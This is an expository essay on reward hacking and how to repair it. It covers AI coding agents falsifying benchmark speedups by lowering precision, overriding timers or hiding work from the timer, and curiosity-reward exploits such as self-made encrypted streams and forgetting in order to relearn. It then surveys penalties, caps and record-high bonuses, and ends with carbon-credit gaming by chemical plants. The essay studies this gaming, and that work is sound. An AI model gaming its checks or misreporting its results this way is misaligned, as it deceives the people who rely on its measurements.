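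A fixed baseline also becomes too low as it goes out of date, though this problem is milder. *FastKernels* re-times its references whenever a new version of one major library appears. Over 127 days, the typical reference model's throughput rose by 3 per cent on one kind of processor and 7 per cent on a newer kind. On the newer processor, a kernel 1.5 times as fast as the old reference is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as the current one. The designers prepare a new release when the throughput of any family of models changes by more than 10 per cent, so the baseline changes, but the agent does not control when or by how much.

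*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) goes further and measures kernels against the limits of the hardware, which no program can lower. But an improvement depends on two measurements, and an agent that can't change the baseline can still falsify its own result. The benchmark's checks rejected 14.5 per cent of submissions. The most common offence, in 6.4 per cent of all submissions, was computing at a lower precision than the task allowed. Another 3.3 per cent overrode the timing functions, and 2.5 per cent moved work to where the timer did not record it.

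## Rewards for learning and the creation of puzzles

A designer can also reward an agent for increases in its own knowledge or skill. Designers use these curiosity rewards when the task itself gives feedback too rarely. A cleaning robot that has run out of dirt can earn more only if the floor gets dirty again. Likewise, an agent that already understands its surroundings can earn more only if it meets something it doesn't understand, which it may be able to create itself.

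### Compression progress

The best-known proposal measures knowledge by how well an agent can compress its experience. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has the agent keep a complete record of what it has observed and done. A program called the compressor searches this record for regularities that let it encode the record in fewer bits. One of his examples is Newton's law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to write down and shortens every record of a falling apple. Good predictions also save bits, because an event that the agent gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, while an event it gave 1/1,000 takes about ten.

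Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to encode the history h with the compressor p. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, count the bits that describe the compressor's model as well as those that describe the data given the model, so the agent can't save bits by hiding the data in the model. When learning turns the compressor p into p′, the reward is

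C(p, h) − C(p′, h).

Both terms use the same history, up to the present moment. Otherwise every new observation would count as a loss, because it makes the history longer.

To earn a reward, an agent needs data that it can learn to encode in fewer bits than it does now. An agent that sits in the dark earns nothing, because its history already takes about as few bits to encode as possible. An agent watching white noise also earns nothing, because a million bits of noise take a million bits to encode, however long the agent studies them.

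Attraction to noise is a different fault, which rewarding progress was meant to fix. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for their prediction errors. A year later he pointed out that such agents would concentrate on noise, where the errors stay high. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) mentions an agent that became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images.

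*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) compared the two rewards using a scheduler that chose what a model would train on next, from 24 kinds of grid puzzle with a learnable rule and 8 kinds of pure noise. The scheduler spent 50 per cent of the training on noise when rewarded for prediction error, and 22 per cent when rewarded for progress on a fixed test set. Choosing at random gives 25 per cent, so the reward for progress stopped the scheduler from favouring noise but did little to make it avoid noise.

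### Yudkowsky's objection

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), in a report written during the talk, noted his point that what matters is how the number of bits we have to store changes as we learn, not the number itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected from the audience and retold the exchange in a talk, *AI Alignment* (2016). As he remembers it, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the only goal an AI would need and said this goal would lead to science and art. Yudkowsky answered that an agent could get far larger gains in compression from a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

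A key is a short string of bits that controls the encryption. Without it, a well-encrypted stream looks random. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. The agent earns reward for every bit it saves, whatever the data are about.
2. It can build a device that draws a random key and uses it to encrypt something regular, such as a long row of ones.
3. Until the device reveals the key, the agent lacks the computing power to find the regularity.
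4. With the key, the agent can replace the whole stream by the key and a description of the encryption method.
5. The device can draw a new key each time.
6. Running the device earns more than studying anything else would in the same time.

The third premise fails if the agent picks the key itself and remembers it, because the stream is then compressible from the start. So the device needs a source of randomness that the agent doesn't observe. The sixth premise is a guess about circumstances, but it is plausible because the device can print as fast as its hardware allows, while laws of nature are hard to find.

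Suppose the key has 128 bits, the stream has a million, and the encryption method takes 5,000 bits to describe. The table gives the length of the encoded history in bits.

| Round | Before | After the stream and key arrive | After recoding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,128 | 5,128 | 995,000 |
| 2 | 5,128 | 1,005,256 | 5,256 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 5,256 | 1,005,384 | 5,384 | 1,000,000 |

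From the second round on, the agent learns nothing but a random key and earns a million bits for it.

If we add up the rewards over the agent's life, most terms cancel, leaving the total number of bits the observations took to encode when they arrived, minus the number the whole history takes at the end. After ten rounds, that is 10,001,280 − 6,280 = 9,995,000 bits. The agent isn't penalized when new data lengthen the history, but it earns reward for shortening it again. The cleaning robot gained reward from dumped dirt in the same way.

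Penalizing losses would not fix this problem well. If the agent lost one bit of reward for every bit that new data added to its encoded history, its total reward would depend only on how short that history was at the end. It would therefore do best to sit in the dark, where new data would add little to the history.

### Replies

Schmidhuber's agent gets bored with data it can already compress and with data it expects never to compress. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes the ideal object of attention as something the agent can't yet compress but expects to after more learning. The encrypted stream fits that description when its key is about to appear. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in objects that allow shorter descriptions of what a system has already stored, as the revealed key does.

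A better reply is that the objection depends on how the agent counts running time. In 2009 Steve Rayhawk raised a version of the objection that uses a random number generator instead of encryption, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) works out when it holds. The generator stretches a seed of n bits into a random-looking sequence of 2ⁿ bits. If running time isn't counted, the agent can store the opening of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that opening. This takes a number of bits proportional to n, as storing the seed does, so learning the seed gains nothing. If the agent counts the logarithm of running time, another measure Schmidhuber suggests, the gain is at most about log n bits.

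Looks adds that this helps only agents with enough computing power to try every seed, and compression progress is meant for agents that lack it. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

His own suggestion is to weight the data by importance, giving no weight to random-looking sequences and some weight to books or faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. This weighting would stop the device in its original form, but the designer would have to decide what matters, including whether an encrypted copy of a book counts as a book.

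Schmidhuber's written proposal is also more modest than the one Yudkowsky attacked. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommends curiosity as an aid where external rewards are rare. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". An agent with external rewards will run the device only if the saved bits are worth more to it than the work it neglects. The objection seems to me decisive against compression progress as an AI's only goal, but if compression progress is a small bonus added to a task reward, the objection is a reason to be careful about the size of the bonus.

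### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent needs more bits to encode a new observation if the observation is hard to compress or if the agent is currently bad at compressing. The agent can therefore increase its reward by forgetting.

The simplest case is a reward that counts only improvements. Mittal and Gupta tested one by moving a model back and forth between a better and a worse state. The reward totaled 1.42 in units of prediction loss, although the model ended 0.07 worse than it began. The total exceeded the model's net improvement in all 20 runs. The researchers produced the cycle themselves, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that an agent would discover the cycle on its own.

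Compression progress can reward forgetting even if the agent loses one unit of reward for every bit that forgetting adds to the encoded history. Suppose a machine prints 1,000 bits an hour by a rule that takes 100 bits to state. After an hour, the agent learns the rule, shortens the 1,000 bits to 100, and earns 900. If it remembers the rule, it can encode all later output without adding any bits, so it earns nothing more. If it forgets the rule, it loses the 900, and the next 2,000 bits are stored at full length. When it relearns the rule, it shortens 3,000 bits to 100 and earns 2,900, for a net gain of 2,000 from forgetting.

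To earn rewards by forgetting and relearning, an agent needs some control over its own memory. It might delete stored knowledge, or train a neural network on unrelated material until the old skill is gone. As with any rewarding cycle, the agent must also be able to return to its earlier state, so the evidence must survive somewhere and relearning must not take too much effort. Schmidhuber's design makes deliberate forgetting difficult because the compressor trains on the full stored history and runs separately from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

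*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that invents its own tasks and isn't allowed to forget how to solve earlier ones. The system accepts a new task and a modified solver only after showing that the old solver fails at the new task and that the modified solver succeeds at it and at every earlier task. Losing a skill and relearning it therefore can't count as progress. Trivial tasks, such as copying an input, stop qualifying once the solver can do them in general.

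However, these rules don't require a task to be worth doing. Answering one arbitrary string of bits with another would qualify, so the system could keep setting itself such tasks until it ran out of room to memorise the answers.

### The limit on what there is to learn

An agent that learns about a fixed unknown has only so much to gain. Suppose someone has hidden a ball in one of eight boxes, and each box is equally likely. The agent's uncertainty, or entropy, is the average of log₂(1/probability) over the possible answers, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about the unknown X, and H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty left after an observation Y. The expected information gained is

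H(X) − H(X | Y).

Over a series of observations, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. The final uncertainty can't be negative, so the expected total can't exceed H(X). If each yes-or-no question rules out half the remaining boxes, the agent gains 1 bit from each of the first three questions and nothing after that.

The agent can exceed this limit if it is rewarded when its uncertainty falls but not penalised when it rises. Suppose a lamp has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A quick test rules out a fault 80 per cent of the time and otherwise raises the chance of one to 50 per cent, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent can then open the lamp to find out whether it is faulty. An increase-only reward gives 0.47 bits when the test rules out a fault, and 1 bit when the agent opens the lamp after the test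 has raised its uncertainty. The average is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.58 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty. Opening the lamp at once would earn only 0.47 bits.

Even without that flaw, the limit holds only while the thing to be learned stays fixed. If the agent can shuffle the boxes with its camera off, each shuffle gives it another 3 bits to gain, so a hundred shuffles would give it 300. Yudkowsky's device creates 128 bits of uncertainty with each new key. An ideal reasoner that knew the encryption method would gain only those 128 bits per round, since the key determines the stream. The agent in the table earned nearly 8,000 times as much because compression progress also rewards it for what it couldn't compute. Rewarding information gain instead would make the reward from the device much smaller, but the agent could still keep collecting it forever.

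Mittal and Gupta restore the limit by holding constant what the agent has to learn. They reward it for improvement on a test set that it can't choose, change or inspect, and subtract any decline. The total reward is then the first test loss minus the last, so the agent gains nothing by forgetting and relearning. It also gains nothing by decrypting a stream it made itself, unless the practice helps with the test.

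In the experiments, progress measured on the agent's own data came to about 29 or 30, while progress on the sealed test was about 0.7. A sealed test can still leak information through its scores. An attacker that saw its score after every attempt eventually fitted the test questions, and its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24. Rounding the scores, or testing on fresh samples, kept the excess below the allowance of 1.64 calculated for chance errors. However, a sealed test gives the agent no reward for discoveries outside the test, and making such discoveries is much of the purpose of curiosity.

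### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

When curiosity only supplements a task reward, designers often shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour stops. That can also remove the benefit, and it doesn't guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Forbes and colleagues tried to get this guarantee from potential-based shaping. The original theorem doesn't cover most curiosity bonuses, because they depend on what the agent has seen throughout training, not just on the current state.

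They proved that the potential may depend on any of this without changing the best policies, as long as the agent's action at each step can't affect the average of what shaping adds from that step onwards. That amount is still only the discounted final potential minus the current one.

Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), converts a bonus into this form. If the potential comes from the running total of the bonuses, the bonus at every step but the last already has the form of a potential difference, so only the last step has to change, to subtract what the agent has received. With γ = 0.99, an agent that received 1 point of curiosity bonus at each of 99 steps would lose about 170 points at the hundredth. The method assumes that no bonus depends on what the agent will do later.

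Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in two small grid worlds, one where the agent needs a key to open a door and one where it walks near a cliff. PBIM prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training, though the tests were modest. Later methods have spread the repayment over the episode or relaxed it. According to Bahrpeyma, how quickly a bonus can change before learning becomes unstable is still an open question.

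With full repayment, an agent that runs the encryption device all day has to return all the reward it earned from the device by evening, so only its work on the task counts. The agent in Yudkowsky's objection has no task, so it would earn zero in total whether it ran the device, studied physics or sat in the dark.

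## Penalties for back-and-forth change, caps and record-high bonuses

Penalizing an agent for every loss stops it from gaining by undoing and redoing its work, but it also penalizes setbacks that lead to a better result. A robot may have to move a sofa to clean behind it, and a player may have to walk away from the exit to get around a wall. Some designers therefore still reward only increases, but penalize the agent for changing direction or limit how often or how much it can be rewarded.

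### Names for a thrash penalty

A charge for changing something back and forth could be called a thrash penalty, but that is not a settled term. The closest common name is switching cost. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) charges an agent a fixed amount whenever its action differs from the one before. In *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs* (2022), the charge depends on the size of the change. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) instead uses "switching cost" to mean the number of times a learning algorithm replaces its policy between episodes. Limiting that number wouldn't stop an agent from looping within an episode.

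Control engineers call rapid switching "chattering" and often penalize changes in action to prevent it. *Reinforcement learning for spin torque oscillator tasks* (2025) describes a controller that tunes a magnetic device by adjusting a current and a magnetic field. Sudden jumps use more energy and may damage the device, so the controller loses reward in proportion to the square of each change. Training converged more smoothly with this penalty.

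These penalties apply to changes in the agent's actions, not to changes in the score, and an agent can loop without changing its action. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles could hold the handlebars at a nearly constant angle, so a penalty on action changes would have reduced its reward very little. To stop the agent from gaining reward by looping, the designer has to penalize reversals in the score.

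### What a charge per reversal stops

Suppose the agent earns a for each unit gained, lets the score fall by h, and then restores it. The score changes direction twice in each cycle, at the top and at the bottom. If each reversal costs p, then without discounting or effort the cycle pays when

a·h > 2p.

The cleaning robot earns 1 point per unit cleaned and dumps 10 units at a time. Each cycle of dumping and cleaning incurs the penalty twice, so the penalty must be at least 5 points to remove the gain. At 2 points, each cycle still gains 10 − 4 = 6 points. In a 100-step shift, the robot does best by dumping eight times, which earns 90 − 32 = 58 points, compared with 10 for cleaning once.

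A fixed penalty per reversal also favours large swings. Suppose the robot lets dirt out one unit at a time, as slowly as it picks it up. Without a penalty, it earns half a point per step for a swing of any size. With a penalty of 2 points per reversal, a swing of 4 units earns nothing, a swing of 5 earns 0.1 points per step and a swing of 10 earns 0.3, so the robot does better with fewer, bigger messes. The bicycle would likewise do better with wider circles. If it earned a point per metre of progress and the penalty were 30 points per reversal, it would lose 20 points on each lap with a radius of 20 metres but gain 40 on each lap with a radius of 50.

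A charge proportional to the loss grows as fast as the reward, so the size of the swing doesn't affect whether a cycle is profitable. If the charge per unit lost equals the reward per unit gained, the rule becomes the symmetric difference. Charging for the square of each change stops large swings but not small ones, which is the opposite of what a fixed charge does. The table shows the profit from one cycle when the score falls in one step and recovers in the next.

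| Size of swing | Reward for the rise | Profit with 2.5 per reversal | Profit with 1 per unit lost | Profit with 0.1 × the square of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

An agent can also avoid most of a squared penalty by moving slowly. If it spreads the fall of 10 over ten steps and the recovery over ten more, the penalty is 0.1 per step and 2 for the whole cycle, which leaves a net reward of 8.

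### Corrections that no longer pay

A charge high enough to stop gaming can stop useful work too. Suppose the designer sets the charge just above 5 points, and a dog leaves four units of mud on a clean floor. Cleaning it up earns the robot 4 points but reverses the direction of the score, which triggers the larger charge. The robot leaves the mud, at least until more builds up. The designer could count only reversals that the robot causes, but then the robot could gain points again by opening the garden door for the dog.

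Experiments with action penalties found a similar drawback. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) studied simulated robots that tend to apply full force in one direction or the other. Penalties on large or changing actions reduced this tendency, but according to the paper, adding them naively may force an agent into worse behaviour.

Mladenov and colleagues used switching costs to help an agent cope with noise. In their model of a recommendation service, "Chocolate" items attract more attention now but lower the user's satisfaction over time, while "Kale" items do the reverse. The long-run difference between recommending one and the other is so small that errors in estimating satisfaction can hide it. With a switching cost, the agent repeats its action until the accumulated advantage of changing exceeds the cost. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes the same effect, which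 it calls a margin, for agents that choose among routines lasting several steps.

The switching cost brought modest improvements, but agents did worse with too high a cost than with none. The experiment measured the penalty's effect on performance but couldn't test how well it prevents gaming, because the agents had no cycle to exploit. Such a penalty also requires the agent to track its previous action, because the same action in the same state can now earn different rewards.

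### Charging for repeated states

A designer can also penalize the agent for repeating itself. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) subtract 1 point each time an agent repeats an action in the same state within an episode. They wanted the agent to explore efficiently in tasks that reward only success. To detect more repetition, they cropped the agent's view to five sizes, from 9 by 9 cells down to 2 by 1, and the agent learned separate values for each. An agent that keeps walking into a wall sees the same small view each time, and it can apply what it learns there to other walls.

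In a large MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, agents with this penalty found the goal within 10,000 steps, while agents that explored at random or received a bonus for rarely seen views did not. Wagner and colleagues report much faster learning than with rival methods in three of six MiniGrid environments. Their agents struggled when objects came in many colours, because they stored values in a table that treated each colour as something new. Each result comes from only three training runs.

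They did not combine the penalty with an increase-only reward, but we can work out the effect. In the grid where Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents looped, pacing between two neighbouring cells earns at most 0.118 points per six-step round trip. Once the agent began repeating the trip, the penalty would take away 6 points each time. The agent would have a strong reason to go to the goal, which ends the episode.

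The penalty doesn't help with the cleaning robot, because resting also counts as repetition. A robot that cleans once and then stands still repeats itself in 89 of its 100 steps. A robot that cleans and dumps all day also repeats itself in 89 steps, because its cycle contains only 11 different combinations of state and action. Both lose 89 points, so the robot that dumps still scores 81 points more. To remove that advantage, the designer would have to exempt resting from the penalty or end the shift as soon as the floor is clean.

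### Waiting periods and caps

A waiting period prevents an agent that has earned a reward from earning another for a set time. Suppose the cleaning robot earns nothing for 20 steps each time it finishes the floor. It can dump its bag during the wait and start cleaning as soon as rewards resume, so a cycle takes 30 steps instead of 11. In a 100-step shift, it earns 40 points instead of 91. In an endless shift with γ = 0.99, repeatedly dumping and cleaning is worth about 37 points instead of 91, which is still almost four times as much as cleaning once.

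The wait would have to last 90 steps to remove all the profit from a 100-step shift. The robot would then earn nothing for cleaning up after the dog either. CoastRunners had a built-in waiting period, since its targets took time to reappear, and the agent timed its laps to match.

A related restriction makes the agent keep each action for a fixed number of steps. Mladenov and colleagues tried three and five steps in their recommendation model, and in some settings nearly doubled the agent's performance under noise. They prove that the best policy under this restriction loses at most

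2kL/(1 − γ)

compared with the best unrestricted policy, where k is the number of steps and L is the most that the long-run value of an action can change from one step to the next. The loss is small if the environment changes slowly. However, the agent can't react to a sudden event until the period is over. The restriction also does little against the cleaning robot, since holding each action for five steps would lengthen its cycle only from 11 steps to 15.

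A cap limits the total reward instead of the rate. If the robot can earn at most 10 points per shift, it gains nothing by dumping dirt once it has collected 10 units. But the designer has to guess how much dirt there will be. On a day with only 6 units, a robot that can tip out part of its bag can earn 4 more points by dumping dirt and collecting it again. On a day with 15 units, it has no reason to collect the last 5.

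A low cap can still work for a bonus meant only to guide learning, such as the credit that Andre and Teller's soccer programs received for kicking the ball.

### One-time milestones

A milestone bonus rewards an event only the first time it happens. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of having language models write reward functions, with examples of both repeated and one-time bonuses. In one MiniGrid task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One model-written reward added 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned about as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

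This was a repeatable event bonus, not an increase-only reward, but limiting repetition addresses both faults. In their more detailed prompt, Wang and colleagues tell the model to "prefer one-time milestones recorded in state". The reward program then records which bonuses the agent has already received and clears that record when a new episode begins.

In one series of revisions, the language model saw the results of a 500-episode trial before each revision, and the final version was used to train an agent for 3,000 episodes.

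| Version | Main features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | One-time bonuses for the key (0.2) and door (0.25), plus 0.01 per step holding the key | 29% |
| First revision | No bonus for holding the key; a bonus for each new farthest position to the right | 67% |
| Second revision | One-time bonuses raised to 0.5; more bonuses for distance and exploration | 78% |
| Final | No exploration bonuses; a penalty after 60 steps without movement | 99% |

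In the initial version, holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. Removing that bonus probably helped, but each revision changed several things at once and the final agent trained for longer. Across ten runs, success averaged 58 per cent when the reward was written once and 98 per cent when it was revised. When both approaches used the detailed prompt, the averages were 79 and 95 per cent, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using one-time bonuses instead of repeated ones.

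Wang and colleagues also point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. If the agent earns half a point for opening a door it doesn't need, it will take the detour whenever the penalty for the extra time is less than half a point. One-time bonuses do have the advantage of not rewarding an agent for lowering its starting point. If the robot earns 10 points the first time the floor is spotless, however dirty it was at the start, it gains nothing by making the floor dirtier beforehand.

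A first-time rule can also repair a reward that is close to the increase-only form. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, give an agent a bonus for moving from familiar states to novel ones:

max(0, novelty(next) − α·novelty(now)).

The factor α is a constant, and 0.5 worked best in their tests. They clip the bonus at zero so that the agent isn't penalized for returning to familiar states. They explain that this bonus alone can leave an agent "going back and forth" between a novel state and the one before it, so they give it only on the agent's first visit to a state in each episode. Performance fell when they removed that restriction. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) still uses the bonus with the first-visit rule.

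The program has to recognise a state it has seen before, which is easy on a small grid but hard from camera images. Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that methods of this kind depend critically on counting visits within an episode and do poorly when there are too many possible states. If a clock is visible in the camera image, for example, every moment looks like a first visit, so an agent could earn the bonus again on each trip.

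### Record-high bonuses

If the designer places milestones at every level of the score, they become a record-high bonus, which rewards the agent only when the score exceeds its highest value so far. Let M_t be the highest score up to step t, so that M₀ is the starting score Φ₀. The reward at each step is M_t − M_(t−1), and without discounting the rewards add up to

M_T − Φ₀.

With a record-high bonus, the total reward can't exceed the best possible score minus the starting score, however often the agent goes back and forth. The bonus applies the symmetric difference to the agent's record instead of its current score. Since the record never falls, the agent never loses reward. The cleaning robot can earn up to 10 points in a shift, and dumping its bag doesn't let it earn more.

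In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used this bonus to train agents on levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Their benchmark rewards movement to the right and subtracts the same amount for movement to the left. But some levels require the player to go left for a while, and in one an average player takes 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 agent steps, to get back to the earlier farthest point. At γ = 0.99, which one of their algorithms used, a reward 300 steps away is discounted to 5 per cent of its original value, so the immediate penalty for going left would far outweigh the later reward for returning.

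They therefore trained their agents with a bonus for increases in the farthest position reached, which gave "a sizable performance boost". The agents still had to discover when to turn back, because the bonus doesn't indicate when to do so.

Record-high bonuses especially suit search, where a program can save the best result it finds. In *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to split a network's points into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the largest total weight. The agent moves one point at a time and can reverse its moves. It earns a reward when it beats its best division so far in the episode, and loses nothing when a move makes the division worse. It also earns a small one-time bonus for each new division that no single move can improve. The final answer is the best division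 from any step, so the agent doesn't need to end on it.

On one type of random network with 100 points, the agent's answers were typically 99 per cent as good as the best known, compared with 92 per cent for an earlier method that could not undo its choices. On another type with 200 points, the earlier method did slightly better, with 94 per cent to the agent's 93.

The agent has to know its record to predict its reward. From a score of 50, a route to 80 is worth 20 points if the agent's record is 60, but nothing if its record is 90. *To the Max* (2024) makes this point about agents that try to maximise the highest reward they ever receive, and adds the record to the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same approach for other goals that are not sums of rewards.

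Barrett and colleagues let their agent observe how far its current score was below its record. When they removed this and several other observations, the agent did worse than the earlier method. For that test they also had to replace the record-high bonus with the plain change in score, so the missing observations may not explain the whole drop.

A clean floor can't be saved like a file, so it has to be kept clean after the robot sets its record. But once the floor is spotless, the robot can earn no more record-high bonuses that shift and has no reason to keep it that way. If a dog then brings in mud, an increase-only reward would reward the robot for removing it, but a record-high bonus would not. The robot even has a reason to empty its bag onto the floor and leave the dirt there if that saves a trip to the bin.

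Under a record-high bonus, a faulty measurement also does lasting damage. Suppose a sensor reads 100 once when the true score is 80. The robot receives 20 points it hasn't earned, and later receives nothing for a real improvement from 80 to 100. Under the symmetric difference, the robot would lose those 20 points at the next correct reading.

The robot can still gain by lowering its starting score if its record resets every morning. The designer could carry the record over from day to day, but then the robot would earn nothing more after its first spotless floor.

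### Which repair stops which exploit

The table compares the repairs without discounting. "Spoiling the result" means undoing the work after earning the reward and leaving it undone.

| Repair | Repeating a cycle | Lowering the start | Spoiling the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per reversal | Stops small swings only | Still pays | Costs one charge at most | Small corrections stop paying |
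| Charge equal to the loss | Stops it | Still pays | Costs the full loss | Useful setbacks can be hard to learn |
| Charge for repeated states | Stops it if resting is exempt or success ends the episode | Still pays | May cost nothing | The program must recognise repetition |
| Waiting period | Slows it | Still pays | Costs nothing | Genuine repairs may earn nothing |
| Cap on the total | Limits it | Limited by the cap | Costs nothing | Work beyond the cap earns nothing |
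| One-time milestones | Stops it | No gain if the bonus is the same from any start | Costs nothing | Bonuses can encourage detours |
| Record-high bonus | Stops it | Still pays | Costs nothing | Restoring a lost gain earns nothing |

A designer can combine two of these repairs by paying a record-high bonus during the episode and subtracting M_T − Φ_T at the end, which is how far the final score has fallen below the record. The total is then

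(M_T − Φ₀) − (M_T − Φ_T) = Φ_T − Φ₀,

the same as under the symmetric difference. The agent could go backwards without an immediate penalty, but would lose reward for any gain it failed to restore by the end. With discounting, however, a deduction at the end counts for less than its face value, so the agent may still accept it in return for a smaller benefit now. The robot could also leave the floor dirty for most of the shift at no cost, as long as it cleaned up before the end.

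## Evidence from carbon credits, share options and school targets

People and firms also respond to rewards for improvement. Researchers study their responses by comparing periods or groups that faced different rules, because they can't rerun a company under a different reward as they can a simulated robot.

### Making a waste gas in order to destroy it

A chemical plant that makes extra waste and earns money by destroying it is the closest industrial match for the robot that dumps dirt and cleans it up. Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce the gas HFC-23 as waste. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a plant in a developing country could receive 11,700 credits for each tonne of the gas it burned and sell them to buyers in countries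 with emissions targets.

In 2005 the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body, put the cost of destroying HFC-23 at less than $0.50 per credit. Suppose a credit sells for $10 and a plant makes 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a waste rate of 3 per cent. Each tonne of HCFC-22 then brings in 351 credits worth $3,510, and burning the gas costs at most about $175. The plant could earn more by making HCFC-22 that nobody needed or by letting the waste rate rise. In a UNFCCC example, raising the credited rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent on 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 yields 23,400 more credits.

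This repeated cycle meets all the conditions for being profitable. If the score is minus the amount of unburned HFC-23, making the gas lowers the score without a penalty, and burning it raises the score and earns credits.

Regulators foresaw the problem and set two caps, which the UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes. The first limited the HCFC-22 output on which a plant could earn credits to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The second limited the credited waste rate to 3 per cent or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower.

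Plants could still game the scheme below the caps. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, used 163 monitoring reports to show that 11 of the 17 plants that had received credits kept their waste rates at or just above the cap, although rates had varied much more before the scheme. One Chinese plant's lowest annual rate before the scheme was 1.64 per cent. During five months when it had used up its allowance and could earn no more credits, its rate averaged 1.1 per cent, about a third lower.

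Plants also timed their production to fit the crediting rules. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or shut down, and resumed on the first day of the next crediting year. The UNFCCC counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap.

Waste rates can change for reasons other than gaming. The UNFCCC points out that they depend on how hard a plant is running and on the type and age of its catalyst. Operators also have a reason to keep the rate low that has nothing to do with credits, because waste uses up fluorine. But the Chinese plant's output was in its normal range during the five months when its waste rate was 1.1 per cent, and an ageing catalyst wouldn't make so many plants settle just above their caps. The evidence is limited because only two plants had a whole reporting period without credits, though the waste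 rate fell in both.

The plants may also have worsened their own starting points. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, the scheme became public in 2003, but regulators based the caps on records through 2004. For at least a year, then, higher output could earn plants more credits later. The paper cites earlier evidence that plants did increase their emissions during that period. A plant needed to do this only once to benefit for a crediting period of seven or ten years.

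Munnings and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scheme probably had little effect on total emissions. The caps stayed fixed while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so plants also destroyed gas without receiving credits for it. Across 12 plants in China and Mexico, this uncredited destruction nearly matched the credits issued for reductions that weren't real. The result depends on projections of what plants would have emitted without the scheme, which range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23 for developing countries between 2002 and 2013. Even if the totals balance, individual plants had an incentive to make more waste.

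### When regulators removed the caps

Russian plants provide a test in the opposite direction, because their caps disappeared partway through. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme for countries with their own emissions targets. The scheme left most supervision to the host country. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises an analysis by Schneider and Kollmuss of four plants at two sites. Two made HCFC-22, and two made sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even stronger greenhouse gas, some of which escapes as waste during production.

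Three of the plants started with safeguards like those in the Clean Development Mechanism, but the projects dropped them in June 2011, retroactively to January 2010. Waste generation at these plants jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not from more useful product. The fourth plant never had safeguards. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants together received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued to them for periods without safeguards.

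The sudden jump at several plants is hard to explain by wear or market demand. A more serious alternative to deliberate overproduction is that some of the waste was reported but never produced. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF₆ at the fourth plant amounted to 16.9 per cent of useful output between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2 per cent before. But the plant's owners developed the project only in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits for the earlier years retroactively. Unless they expected to be able to do so, they had no reason to make extra waste in 2008.

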